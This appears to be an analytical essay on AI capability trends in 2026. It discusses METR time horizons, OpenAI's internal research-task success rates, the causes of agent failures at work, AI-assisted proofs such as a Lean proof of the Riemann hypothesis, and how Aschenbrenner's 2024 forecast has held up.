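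Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

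The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

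Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. A METR researcher estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. A program scores every task, no task involves other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR lists these differences from real work itself, and adds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Witkin goes too far, because a model that can finish a day-long programming task can do something useful that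 GPT-4 couldn't. But his list describes much of what makes a job hard.

Automatic scoring also causes a problem, because developers can use any task that a program can grade to train models with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as well. Such uneven progress is what we would expect if models were improving at separate skills rather than at reasoning in general.

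METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that when models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. The result on evaluations is harder to interpret because we don't know how many evaluations designed by people would have satisfied the same staff. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so their judgement is improving, although it is still behind.

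### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published results from its own researchers' work, which is closer to a real criterion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of task:

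| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, even though developers train models heavily on code. Skill at self-contained programming problems evidently doesn't fully carry over to work on a company's own large systems. The kinds of task may also differ in length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of subject.

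*Research acceleration* doesn't follow a fixed set of tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, explains that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they began to delegate harder work, the figures understate the agents' improvement. The agents are certainly valuable to their users. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep the agents.

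OpenAI's two rates allow a rough comparison with METR's. If we treat 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

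Some of this gap comes from the way METR counts time. Its contractors see a project for the first time, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's figures imply. A 2.2-hour OpenAI task could then count as 22 hours in METR's terms, close to the 27 hours METR reports. Differences in context could therefore explain most of the gap at a 50% success rate.

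At an 80% success rate, dividing Naam's factor of 33 by ten still leaves a factor of 3.3 unexplained, which suggests that models fail on short, ordinary tasks more often than the benchmark predicts. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 3.3 is a delay of about six months, and the full factor of 33 is about 18 months. Benchmark results may therefore predict results at work, but six to 18 months too early. Naam thinks the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend, but the same pattern could appear if the delegated tasks became harder.

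### Why models fail at work

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it lacks information, tools or reliability.

Missing context is the most plausible cause. METR compares its time horizons to the work of a new employee or freelancer, and even an excellent programmer needs weeks to learn a company's systems. A developer could test this by giving the model the project's documents and past discussions, but the model must also be able to use them. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, cites OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.4 on finding several specified passages in a long text. Accuracy fell from 97.3% in short texts to 36.6% in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens. More context would therefore have helped that model less than it would help a person.

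Astra's score on the ARC games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when a different harness preserved its reasoning. This is the best evidence that tools and memory can limit a capable model's performance. The evidence for office work is less clear. Naam adjusted for faulty tools, which lengthened OpenAI's horizon somewhat, but he says this changed none of his overall conclusions.

Reliability is easier to measure because researchers can run the same task again. METR normally runs each task six times. On its tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only 1.6% of tasks (0.5 to the power of 6). Unreliability therefore explains the mixed results, but on the tasks GPT-5 always failed, it lacked something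 that another attempt couldn't provide.

Kirgis and his colleagues at Princeton also found that newer models' accuracy had risen much faster than their consistency over repeated attempts. Inconsistency is a serious problem at work because someone has to find the mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct.

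The remaining failures are failures of judgement, where more tools or attempts don't obviously help. OpenAI's researchers said they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in pre-training said an agent had suggested important ideas. The researchers might overrate their own contribution, but their opinions agree with METR's finding about the evaluations that models designed.

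### Proofs of famous open problems

Models have done best at research in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies a strict limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a known estimate. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

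The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anthropic has also proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, a problem related to the P versus NP question.

AI results on open mathematical problems are no longer rare. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

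These proofs show that models do more than recall exam answers. The training data couldn't have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. Lenient grading can't explain the result either, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

Djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This suggests that models don't mostly succeed by trying enormous numbers of cases until one disproves a conjecture.

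Even so, mathematics suits models in a way that most work doesn't. Suppose that a model has one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 5,000 independent attempts, it will find at least one proof with a probability of

1 − 0.999^5000 = 99.3%

and Lean will pick out the correct one. If the same model had one chance in 1,000 of writing an excellent business plan, it would also write several in 5,000 attempts, but someone would have to read all of them to find out which they were. A checker can therefore turn a rare success into a dependable one. Djbinder's count includes the problems that fell and not the attempts that failed, so it doesn't reveal how often this happened.

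The same checker can grade millions of practice proofs, so a developer could greatly improve a model's mathematics without improving its legal advice or its prose. Mowshowitz wrote in the same week that AIs remain remarkably bad at writing, but he also quoted two researchers who think Google's new Gemini Neon writes very well. No program can settle that disagreement or supply a training signal for good writing, which is part of the difficulty in improving it.

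The proofs are still some evidence of ability beyond mathematics. Finding one takes planning, noticing dead ends and keeping track of a very long argument, and those skills would be useful in many jobs. But more proofs can't show how far the skills carry over to other work.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast after two years

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner used his school-grade scale to predict that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That year hasn't begun, so the forecast hasn't failed, and several parts have held up well.

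By mid-2025, investment and chip production were growing about as fast as he had expected, although the largest training clusters were smaller than his trend implied. He was also right that longer reasoning, tools and memory would let models use abilities they already had. In 2024, most people would have found it absurd to predict that a language model would help prove the Riemann hypothesis within two and a half years, but his reasoning suggested that kind of progress.

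He also expected AI to speed up AI research, and some evidence now supports this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But they measured the pace of development by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending and other inputs.

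Aschenbrenner's central prediction, a model that can replace a researcher, has not yet come true. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", with people still setting the priorities. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, a few months after Aschenbrenner's forecast period ends.

The school-grade scale did worse than the forecast, because models still don't acquire abilities in the order that people do. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading models perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others most people find simple. It proposes describing a model by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. People planning to give work to the models of late 2026 would need such a profile, because they can't assume, as they normally could with a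 person, that a model able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis will complete more than half of a colleague's afternoon tasks.
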